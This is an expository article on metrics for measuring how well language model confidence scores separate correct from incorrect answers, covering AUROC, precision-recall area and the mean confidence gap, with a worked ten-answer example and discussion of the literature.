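# Measuring how well confidence scores separate correct from incorrect model answers

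## Confidence scores, correctness labels and the two distributions

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers and developers use a rule, called a confidence measure, to give each answer a confidence score. This number should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A score is useful for sorting answers only if correct answers tend to receive higher scores than incorrect ones, a property called discrimination or separation. Researchers and developers measure this property with several metrics, and the choice of metric can change which of two systems ranks higher.

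All of these quantities are computed from a list of answers, each with a confidence score and a correctness label, which is a grader's mark of right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard metrics need only these two inputs per example and that most current benchmarks already supply both. Labels are easy to produce when a program can check an option letter, run a unit test or compare a final number. Free text is harder to grade. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) accept a response if it contains a reference answer verbatim, nearly matches one as a string, or has a word overlap with one that passes a cut-off. Any such rule has to label every answer right or wrong, and its mistakes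 put answers in the wrong group.

Splitting the list by label gives two sets of scores. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have long plotted confidence as two curves on one axis, one for correct trials and one for incorrect. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define sensitivity as the separation between the curves and bias as the overall level of confidence, regardless of correctness. A subject can be highly confident throughout and still have two curves that coincide. Fleming and Lau add that the curves are unlikely to be Gaussian (bell-shaped). Language model scores often cluster at a few values, so their distributions can also be far from Gaussian.

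### Kinds of confidence measure

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence measures on medical consultations. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use the consistency of repeated responses, and four use what the model states about itself. The choice of measure often depends on access to the model, because 16 need its internal states, while the other 11 work on a closed model that returns only text.

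The most direct signal is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.36. A six-token answer with each of these probabilities appearing twice would get only 0.13, because longer answers multiply more probabilities together. Most researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities. This mean token log-probability is −0.34 for both answers, and its exponential, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

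Entropy depends on the whole next-token distribution, not only on the probability of the token the model picked. It is the sum of −p log p over the candidate tokens, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads more evenly. Semantic entropy, a related measure, is calculated by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. Both measures rise with uncertainty, so they must be reversed to serve as confidence scores. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts a minus sign in front, while *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a conversion that equals 1 at zero entropy and decays toward 0. An analyst who forgets this step will find that wrong answers outscore right ones, and may mistakenly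 attribute the result to the model.

A third approach is to ask the model for a percentage confidence along with its answer, and use that percentage as the score. This works on any model, but the scores are much coarser than a percentage scale suggests. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions from three datasets and requested confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those.

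Measuring agreement among samples requires neither access to the model's internals nor a self-report. The analyst asks the same question K times and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence score, a method called self-consistency. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score's precision depends on K. With five samples, it can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. On easy questions, the score is often 1. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which measures agreement across different formats, reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 1 on 60.7% of the questions in one dataset. The method also requires K runs per question, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still scores 1.

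| Measure | Range | More confident means | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | below 0, up to 0 | higher | practically unlimited |
| Next-token entropy | 0 up to the log of the number of tokens | lower | practically unlimited |
| Stated percentage | 0 to 100 | higher | 15–28 in the tests by Dai and Wang |
| Majority share among K samples | 1/K to 1 | higher | at most K |

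Researchers often rescale all of these scores to run from 0 to 1 so that they can share a table. The results look like probabilities but need not be. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) take the negative log-probability of each answer, cap the most extreme 2% of values, and rescale the rest so that the most probable answer in the test set scores 1 and the capped ones score 0. An answer's score therefore depends on which other answers are in the test set, and a 0.7 on one dataset does not mean the same as a 0.7 on another. The rescaling preserves the order of the answers, except for ties at the cap, but it changes their average scores, which matters for any metric built on averages.

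### Discrimination and calibration

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are correct at each score. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, though people often confuse them.

A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help identify the wrong answers, because the distributions for correct and incorrect answers are both a single spike at 90%. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes an imaginary participant who gives 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. A model that did this would have terrible calibration, even though a threshold between 99% and 100% would separate its correct and incorrect answers perfectly.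 If it were right on 60% of questions, its average confidence would be 99.6%, and all the answers it gave 99% confidence would be wrong.

The second model is much easier to repair. An analyst with a sample of labelled answers would soon notice that answers scored 99% are always wrong and could replace that score with 0%. The scores would then be calibrated as well as separated. No rule for converting scores can separate the first model's correct and incorrect answers, because they all have the same score and would all be converted to the same new one.

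Discrimination depends only on the two distributions, whereas calibration also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones score 0.8, and all the others score 0.2. If half of all answers are correct, then 80% of those scored 0.8 are right and 20% of those scored 0.2 are right, which is perfect calibration. If the same model then gets easier questions, so that 90% of its answers are correct, and both distributions stay the same, 97% of the answers scored 0.8 are right and 69% of those scored 0.2 are right. The scores still separate correct from incorrect answers equally well, but the model is now badly underconfident.

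In real data, separation and calibration diverge less. Hobelsberger and colleagues scored answers to grade-school mathematics problems by sequence probability and by CoCoA, a hybrid that combines sequence probability with agreement among samples. Sequence probability separated correct from incorrect answers better. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for CoCoA. CoCoA was slightly better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for sequence probability. These results come from one small model on 500 questions, and the calibration figures partly reflect the rescaling described above. But *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports a consistent trade-off of the same kind across a benchmark of estimators.

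Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration more useful for deployment, and complain that none of the nine recent model releases they examined reports it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, prioritize discrimination. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, withholding enough answers to reduce the rate to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct ones. In practice, research on uncertainty has mostly favored discrimination. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers. Of the 146 that test scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking metrics, which measure discrimination.

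Much of this dispute is about what the scores are for. They need to be calibrated if a patient will use the "80%" beside a diagnosis to decide whether to get a second opinion, but not if a program will only use them to sort answers.

### Uses of a score

The most common use of confidence scores is abstaining, where the system gives the answers whose scores clear a threshold and withholds the others. A low score can also prompt other actions. Liang and colleagues list revising the answer and asking the user to clarify the question, and *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studies systems that pass the question from a small model to a larger one. The score in those systems is the gap in probability between the two most likely options of a multiple-choice question. This gap is not an estimate of the chance of being right, and routing does not require one. Routing performance depends on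 how many questions stay with the small model and how often it is wrong on them, which are both determined by which answers fall on either side of the threshold. A score that ranks the most confident answers in the wrong order may therefore do no harm here, provided they all clear the threshold.

A score that separates correct from incorrect answers across a dataset may not help choose among several answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% right on hard ones. A score that reflects only whether a question is easy or hard will separate correct from incorrect answers very well over the whole dataset, but it cannot help pick the best of ten answers to one question, because all ten get the same score. Semantic entropy has this limitation because it yields one number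 per question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between confidence in a specific answer, which guides accepting, ranking and combining answers, and uncertainty about a question, which guides abstaining and handing over to a human.

Zhou and colleagues show that checking whether the chosen answers improve, instead of using separation metrics, can be misleading. Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving the same wrong answer four times and the correct answer once, and the correct response scores 2 while each wrong one scores 1. The scores rank the responses perfectly. Yet if the system adds up the scores for each answer and chooses the largest total, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. It would also win if the scores were shuffled, so the result of the vote gives no information about how well the scores separate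 correct from wrong responses.

Developers can also use confidence scores to find the model that best signals its own errors. Accuracy is a poor guide to this. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the models tested, 76.2%, but the worst separation, with an AUROC of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing models is harder than comparing two confidence measures on one model's answers, where the correctness labels stay fixed and only the scores change. Two models get different questions wrong, so their groups of correct and incorrect answers differ in size and difficulty.

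### A ten-answer example

Ten invented answers are enough to work through every metric by hand. A model answers ten different questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, with these scores:

| Correctness label | Confidence scores | Number of answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 | 6 | 0.783 |
| Incorrect | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 | 4 | 0.625 |

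The mean score is 4.70/6 ≈ 0.78 for correct answers and 2.50/4 = 0.625 for incorrect ones. The highest score belongs to a correct answer and the two lowest to incorrect ones, but the scores in between overlap. One incorrect answer, at 0.90, ties with two correct answers and scores higher than three others. Another, at 0.70, scores higher than the correct answers at 0.60 and 0.55, so no threshold puts all six correct answers on one side and all four incorrect ones on the other.

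## The probability that a correct answer outranks an incorrect one

To compute AUROC, an analyst pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. A pair earns one point if the correct answer has the higher score, half a point if the two scores tie, and nothing if the incorrect answer has the higher score. AUROC is the total number of points divided by the number of pairs. If C is the score of a random correct answer and I the score of a random incorrect one, then

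AUROC = P(C > I) + ½ P(C = I).

The ten-answer example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, which are easiest to count one incorrect answer at a time:

| Score of the incorrect answer | Correct answers above it | Correct answers tied with it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The points add up to 18, so AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of about 0.5. Reversing a score changes its AUROC to 1 − AUROC, so an analyst who uses entropy and forgets to reverse it might see 0.25 instead of 0.75. In credit scoring, analysts often report the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.5 here and 0 when AUROC is 0.5.

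The 18 points are also the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. U can be calculated from ranks without listing the pairs, which helps because 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers make 25 million pairs. The analyst ranks all the answers from the lowest score to the highest, gives tied answers the average of the ranks they occupy, and adds up the ranks of the correct ones. In the example, these are 3, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 10, which sum to 39. Subtracting 21, the smallest possible sum for six answers, gives U = 18.

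In *ChainUQ*, a method for scoring the reasoning of language models, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define AUROC as the probability that the correct response has the strictly higher score, which leaves out the half point for ties. This makes no difference if a score never repeats a value. In the ten-answer example, leaving out the half point would lower the result to 17/24 = 0.71, while counting ties as full wins would raise it to 19/24 = 0.79. The gap can be much larger for stated percentages and agreement among a few samples, where most answers share a handful of values. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence would get 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how ties are counted, and only 0.5 makes sense for a score that carries no information.

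### The ROC curve

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that comes from wartime radar. Suppose a system gives every answer whose score reaches a threshold and withholds the rest. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the ROC curve plots the share of all correct answers that the system gives (the true positive rate) on the vertical axis and the share of all incorrect answers that it gives (the false positive rate) on the horizontal axis.

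In the example, a threshold of 0.95 accepts one of the six correct answers and no incorrect ones, so the curve first rises to 1/6. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds two correct answers and one incorrect answer, so the curve moves diagonally to a height of 1/2 and a horizontal position of 1/4. As the threshold falls further, the curve rises with each correct answer added and moves right with each incorrect one, until it reaches the top right corner.

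The area under this curve equals the pairwise probability because each incorrect answer adds a column to it. With four incorrect answers, each column is 1/4 wide. A column's height is the share of correct answers already let through, which are the ones that outrank that incorrect answer. For the incorrect answer at 0.70, this share is 4/6, so the column has an area of 4/24, matching its 4 points in the table. Where scores tie, the top of the column slopes, and the area under the slope includes half of the tied pairs. The four columns have areas of 2/24, 4/24, 6/24 and 6/24. By the same argument, the area for any list of answers is U divided by the number of pairs.

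### Changes that leave AUROC the same

AUROC does not change if every score s is replaced with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, because g preserves the order of the scores and any ties. Mean token log-probability and its exponential therefore have the same AUROC, although one is negative and the other lies between 0 and 1. Most of the rescaling that researchers do to fit different scores into one table also leaves AUROC unchanged.

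The function must be strictly increasing to guarantee that AUROC stays the same. Rounding can turn different scores into ties. If the ten answers were labelled only "high" (0.80 and above) or "low", four correct answers and one incorrect one would be high, and AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 17/24 = 0.71. The function must also be the same for every answer. Rescaling scores separately for each question or subject can change the order of answers to different questions, and so change AUROC.

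AUROC also stays the same when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the score distribution within each group does not, because it compares one answer drawn from each group. Replacing each incorrect answer in the example with nine identical copies would cut accuracy from 60% to 14%, but AUROC would still be 0.75 (162 points from 216 pairs). Similarly, in the previous section's calibration example, where every answer scored 0.8 or 0.2, AUROC is 0.80 at both 50% and 90% accuracy.

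In real data, accuracy rarely changes on its own. A harder set of questions usually produces both more mistakes and different kinds of mistakes, which shifts the confidence distributions for correct and incorrect answers. AUROC's invariance to accuracy therefore does not establish whether it can compare models that make different errors.

### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't measure calibration or the size of the gaps between scores. A system that gives all its correct answers 0.51 and all its incorrect ones 0.50 gets a perfect AUROC of 1, as does a system that gives them 1 and 0.

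AUROC also combines all thresholds into one number, although a user will usually work with only one or a few. Consider two confidence scores for the same set of answers:

- Score A gives half of the correct answers 0.9 and everything else 0.5.
- Score B gives half of the incorrect answers 0.1 and everything else 0.5.

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.75, since half of the pairs are in the right order and the other half tie, but they are useful for different jobs. With score A, a system can give half of the correct answers without any errors, which suits a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Score B can remove half of the errors without losing a correct answer, but it cannot pick out any error-free set of answers.

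The ROC curves of these two scores cross. A's is higher at low false positive rates, and B's is higher at rates above one third. In *Measuring classifier performance*, David Hand (2009) warns that when curves cross, the one with the larger area under it can be worse at almost every threshold anyone will use. He expects crossing to be common, because people mostly compare systems of similar quality. Hand cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared various classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) on ten datasets. A single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of the datasets.

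Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve over a restricted range of false positive rates. Suppose a user will never accept a false positive rate above 0.2. Over that range, the average height of the curve is 0.55 for score A, 0.20 for score B and 0.10 for a useless score, so A is clearly better for this user. The unscaled areas are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.2. A partial AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the range and any rescaling. The analyst should also fix the range before seeing the curves, because some ranges favor A and others favor B.

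### Hand's objection and the replies

Hand's deeper objection applies even when curves do not cross, and it starts from how bad each kind of mistake is. A system that withholds low-scoring answers can err by giving a wrong answer or by withholding a correct one. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the system should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 90%. The best threshold therefore depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

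Often nobody knows the cost ratio in advance. A natural response is to assign a probability to each possible ratio, find the lowest achievable loss for each, and average the losses using those probabilities as weights. Hand showed that ranking classifiers by AUROC amounts to doing this with weights that come from the classifier itself, because AUROC weights each threshold by the share of cases the classifier scores there.

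For example, suppose two calibrated confidence scores apply to the same task, and one clusters around 0.95 while the other clusters around 0.6. For the first, AUROC puts the most weight on the case where a wrong answer is about 19 times as harmful as withholding a correct one. For the second, the ratio is about 1.5. But the harm done by a wrong answer depends on the task, not on which score the developer uses. Hand compares this use of AUROC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

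Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier, but someone has to choose that distribution. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) acknowledges that no choice can be fully objective across all problems, and replaces Hand's original default with one that treats the two costs asymmetrically when one class is much rarer.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's objection does not affect the ranking interpretation. The probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one means the same thing for every classifier. Hand criticizes a different use of AUROC, as a summary of how well decisions will turn out.

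They also defend that second use. Hand assumes that the user always finds the best threshold for the costs at hand, which Flach and colleagues consider overly optimistic. They suppose instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that all cost proportions are equally likely. If π is the share of correct answers, the expected loss is then

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + ½[π² + (1 − π)²].

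This loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the cost distribution is the same for every classifier. With the accuracy of 60% and AUROC of 0.75 from the ten-answer example, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.26 = 0.38, so on average 38% of decisions to give or withhold an answer would be wrong. Even with an AUROC of 1, the loss would be 0.26, because a randomly chosen threshold is often too high or too low. The defence is mathematically sound, but few developers would choose a threshold at random.

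Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, restate the objection without referring to how serious each kind of error is. Averaging the share of correct decisions over thresholds taken from a classifier's own scores still means using different thresholds for different classifiers. They accept that AUROC is coherent in one case, screening, where a fixed proportion of cases will be selected whatever their scores. For example, a team may have time to check only the least confident 10% of a model's answers. Even then, they argue, AUROC treats every proportion as equally likely, so checking 90% of the answers would count as much as checking 10%, and this assumption is seldom if ever appropriate.

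The two sides now disagree less than their language suggests. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) connect a range of metrics, including AUROC and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome), to different ways of choosing a threshold. They advise using the method that fits what the user knows about the conditions of use. The objection does not rule out AUROC as a measure of discrimination. But AUROC is a poor basis for choosing which system to deploy when the developer knows how serious each kind of error is, the threshold or the number of answers that people can check, because the developer can then measure performance under those conditions directly.

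### The precision–recall area

Precision is the share of selected answers that belong to the positive class, the class of interest, and recall is the share of that class that the system selects. If correct answers are the positive class, precision is the accuracy of the answers given, and recall is the share of all correct answers that are given. Lowering the threshold for selecting an answer raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall, called AUPRC or PRAUC, is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A common estimate of this area, called average precision, multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adds up the results.

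In the ten-answer example, average precision is 0.79 with correct answers as the positive class. With errors as the positive class and the lowest scores selected first, it is 0.76. The two values have different baselines. A useless score selects correct and incorrect answers in proportion to their numbers, so its precision at every threshold, and therefore its average precision, equals the share of positives. That baseline is 0.60 for correct answers and 0.40 for errors, so 0.76 is the larger improvement over its baseline. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that every precision–recall curve ends at a precision equal to the share of positives, however good the classifier is.

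For a model with 90% accuracy, an uninformative confidence score has an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.9 if correct answers are the positive class and about 0.1 if errors are. A published value is therefore close to meaningless unless the positive class is stated. Yu and colleagues treat correct answers as positive and include random scores among their baselines. The random scores have an area of 0.857 on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and 0.407 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents, although their AUROC is close to 0.5 on both. The best of the ten methods on MuSiQue reaches only 0.559, far below the random scores on StrategyQA. One method on StrategyQA ranks answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.386, and still has an area of 0.836.

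The positive class can also decide which score wins. Applying average precision to scores A and B gives:

| Accuracy | Score | AUROC | Average precision, correct answers positive | Average precision, errors positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 50% | B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 90% | A | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 90% | B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At 50% accuracy, A does better than B when correct answers are treated as the positive class, and B does better when errors are. At 90% accuracy, the difference between them is almost zero with correct answers as positives but very large with errors as positives. Only B has a group of low-scoring answers that are all wrong, which is useful for finding a few errors among many correct answers.

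### Does it suit imbalanced data better?

Many researchers believe that the area under the precision–recall curve is a better measure than AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, supports this view with an imbalanced dataset on which AUROC is 0.95, suggesting near-perfect discrimination, but average precision is only 0.32. It recommends treating the rare class as the positive class.

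AUROC does not measure the share of flagged answers that are errors, and that share depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a system flags 90% of a model's errors and 10% of its correct answers. This two-level score has an AUROC of 0.90 at any accuracy. But the share of flagged answers that are errors falls from 90% when half of all answers are wrong to about 8% when only 1% are. In the second case, a person checking the flags will spend nearly all their time on correct answers. Average precision, with errors as the positive class, falls from 0.86 to 0.08 between the two cases.

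McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the precision–recall area is not a better metric than AUROC for comparing models when classes are imbalanced. A low precision–recall area may describe the difficulty of a task well, but a comparison needs a metric that rewards the right improvements. They prove that, for a given dataset, the two metrics differ only in how they weight false positives. AUROC depends on the average false positive rate when each positive case's score is used as the threshold. The precision–recall area depends on the same average, but with each rate first divided by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. Few cases score above a high threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking affect the precision–recall area more.

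AUROC weights every pair of correct and incorrect answers equally, while average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Suppose six answers, ranked from the highest confidence score to the lowest, are wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right. AUROC is 0.375, and average precision with correct answers as the positive class is 0.65. Swapping the top two answers or the bottom two corrects the order of one pair, so either swap raises AUROC to 0.5. Average precision rises to 0.77 after the top swap but only to 0.68 after the bottom one. Treating errors as the positive class would instead put the most weight on the least confident answers.

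McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, and that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer either metric. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a model will be used, or when missing a positive case is especially harmful. They recommend the precision–recall area when false positives are the greater concern, as when chemists can test only the most promising molecules. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed the precision–recall area was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no support, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

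They also raise a fairness problem. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, improving the precision–recall area tends to improve the ranking within the group where positives are common. In one of their simulations, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area made the ranking worse for the 1% group. The proof assumes a calibrated score and an extreme difference between groups, and results were mixed on real datasets with smaller differences between groups. If the groups are subjects and errors are the positive class, the area could favor confidence scores that work well on subjects where the model often fails.

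*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancer in the esophagus, cites their argument for the view that neither area is always preferable, and adds that neither shows the workload that false alarms create. The older belief persists in research on language models, where Yu and colleagues describe the precision–recall area as particularly informative when the balance of correct and incorrect responses is highly skewed. On StrategyQA, however, their positive class is the common one, so the area has a baseline of about 0.86 and little room to rise.

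The two areas often rank models the same way. *Resolving power* (2023) cites a result by Davis and Goadrich that the areas always agree when one model's curve is above the other's throughout. They can disagree only when the curves cross, which may be why ChainUQ has the higher AUROC on MuSiQue (0.625 against 0.614) while a rival method, UHead, has the higher precision–recall area (0.559 against 0.548). Differences this small could also be noise. *Resolving power* warns that precision–recall curves are imprecise when samples are small or one class is rare, which is when researchers most often recommend them. A test of 200 answers at 95% accuracy contains only ten errors, and moving one of them to the other end of the ranking would change the average precision substantially.

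## Ratios and gaps between average confidences

AUROC compares answers in pairs. A simpler approach is to compare the mean confidence on correct answers with the mean confidence on incorrect ones. The mean gap is the first mean minus the second, and the discrimination ratio is the first divided by the second. In the ten-answer example, the means are 0.783 and 0.625, so the gap is 0.16 and the ratio is 1.25. A score unrelated to correctness has a gap of about 0 and a ratio of about 1.

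The gap equals the average difference in score over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, here a correct and an incorrect answer (*On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression*, 2021). In the example, the differences over the 24 pairs add up to 3.8, and 3.8/24 is 0.16. AUROC uses the same pairs but depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, while the gap also depends on how much higher.

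### The name "discrimination ratio"

"Discrimination ratio" has no fixed definition. Memory researchers use the term for at least two formulas, both from the same test. They let a rat or mouse explore two identical objects, then later replace one with a new object. An animal that remembers the old object should spend more time exploring the new one. Let A be the time spent on the new object and B the time spent on the familiar one.

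*Design and synthesis of new phosphazine and triazole derivatives* defines the discrimination ratio as A/(A + B), written as a percentage. *Solitary and Synergistic Effects of Different Hydrophilic and Hydrophobic Phospholipid Moieties* uses the same name for (A − B)/(A + B). *L-theanine attenuates AlCl3-induced cognitive dysfunction and neurotoxicity in rats* uses both formulas but calls the first the preference index and the second the discrimination index. In *Evaluation of Plant Phenolic Metabolites as a Source of Alzheimer's Drug Leads*, the wording suggests A/B, but the printed formula is A/(A + B).

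| Formula | 30 seconds on the new object, 20 on the familiar one | Ten-answer example | Value with no discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A/(A + B) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| (A − B)/(A + B) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A − B | 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0 |

When A and B are positive, the first three formulas rank results in the same order, because each depends only on A/B. But a published "discrimination ratio" of 0.56 could mean a preference for the old object under the first formula, a weak preference for the new object under the second, or a strong preference for the new object under the third.

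*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses a ratio close to the plain A/B form, but with harm scores instead of confidence. It divides each juror's average harm score on critical responses by the same juror's average on low-harm ones. The paper describes a higher value as a better signal-to-noise ratio, but the formula contains no measure of noise.

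### The discrimination slope and Tjur's coefficient

The mean gap has a more settled history. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, used it to split the Brier score into parts. If a is accuracy, V = a(1 − a), G is the mean gap, S is the average variance of the scores within the two groups, and B is mean confidence minus accuracy, then

Brier score = V + S + B² + VG² − 2VG.

For the ten answers, the formula gives a Brier score of 0.240 + 0.029 + 0.014 + 0.006 − 0.076 = 0.21. Lower Brier scores are better, so a wider gap improves the score and more scatter within the groups worsens it. Yates tested the formula on 38 people who gave the probability of a home win in 20 college basketball games. Their average gap was 0.074, compared with 1 for perfect forecasts. The person with the best Brier score had a gap of 0.280, and the person with the worst had −0.075.

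Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, applied the same analysis to people's confidence in their own answers to general-knowledge questions. They called the gap the "slope" because it equals the slope of a regression line predicting confidence from whether the answer was incorrect (0) or correct (1). The median slope was 0.117 for Chinese subjects, 0.099 for Japanese and 0.089 for Americans. The Chinese subjects' confidence scores also varied the most within the sets of correct and incorrect answers. Relative to that variation, the typical Chinese and Japanese gaps are almost equal.

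Medical statisticians now call this quantity Yates's discrimination slope. In 2009 Tue Tjur proposed it again, as the coefficient of discrimination, to replace R² (the share of variation that a model explains) in logistic regression. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) shows that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the gap equals their variance divided by a(1 − a), the variance of the correctness labels. Like R², the gap is then the share of the variation in correctness that the scores explain. In the earlier calibration example, where a model is right half the time and scores every answer 0.8 or 0.2, the gap is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

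This interpretation fails without calibration. If the same model replaced 0.8 with 1 and 0.2 with 0, the gap would rise from 0.36 to 0.60. The answers would keep the same order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.80, but a fifth of the answers with confidence 1 would be wrong. Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a new biomarker by the integrated discrimination improvement, which is how much the biomarker widens the gap. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* warns that poorly calibrated models may look better on this measure.

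Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the mean gap to measure how well people detect an AI system's mistakes. They showed 210 participants recorded exchanges in which the system placed puzzle pieces following a person's instructions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the system had picked the right piece. Those who saw only the system's original messages had a gap of −0.1 points, meaning they gave right and wrong placements almost the same average ratings. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece raised the gap to 16.8, and adding expressions of doubt as well raised it to 27.7. The researchers had put these doubts only on placements they knew were wrong. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the doubts went, the gap was 8.8.

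These gaps are comparable because every participant rated placements from the same set on the same scale. Comparisons between different confidence measures rarely meet this condition, and the ratio is less robust than the gap.

### Confidence or uncertainty

Suppose confidence measure A averages 0.90 on correct answers and 0.60 on incorrect ones, while measure B averages 0.99 and 0.90. An analyst could compare these averages directly, or subtract each score from 1 and calculate how many times more uncertain the model is when it is wrong.

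| Measure | Confidence, correct over incorrect | Uncertainty, incorrect over correct | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 | 0.40/0.10 = 4 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 | 0.10/0.01 = 10 | 0.09 |

A has the higher ratio for confidence and B has the higher ratio for uncertainty, although the two columns contain the same information. The gap is the same size for confidence and uncertainty, and it favors A. The odds ratio, which first converts each mean p to p/(1 − p), is also the same for both, but it favors B, 11 to 6. So choosing a symmetrical formula does not settle which measure is better. No formula based only on these averages can, because either measure could have the higher AUROC.

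The same reversal appears in the study by Poelitz and colleagues, which also recorded whether participants would accept each placement. With well-targeted doubts, participants accepted 73.7% of correct placements and 36.4% of wrong ones. Those who could see the puzzle board accepted 64.8% and 30.1%. Dividing the acceptance rate for correct placements by the rate for wrong ones gives 2.0 for the doubts and 2.2 for the board, so the board looks better. Dividing the percentage of wrong placements that participants did not accept by the same percentage for correct ones gives 2.4 for the doubts and 2.0 for the board, so the doubts look better. Poelitz and colleagues used the difference between acceptance rates, which was 37.3 points for the doubts and 34.8 for the board, and found no significant difference between the two.

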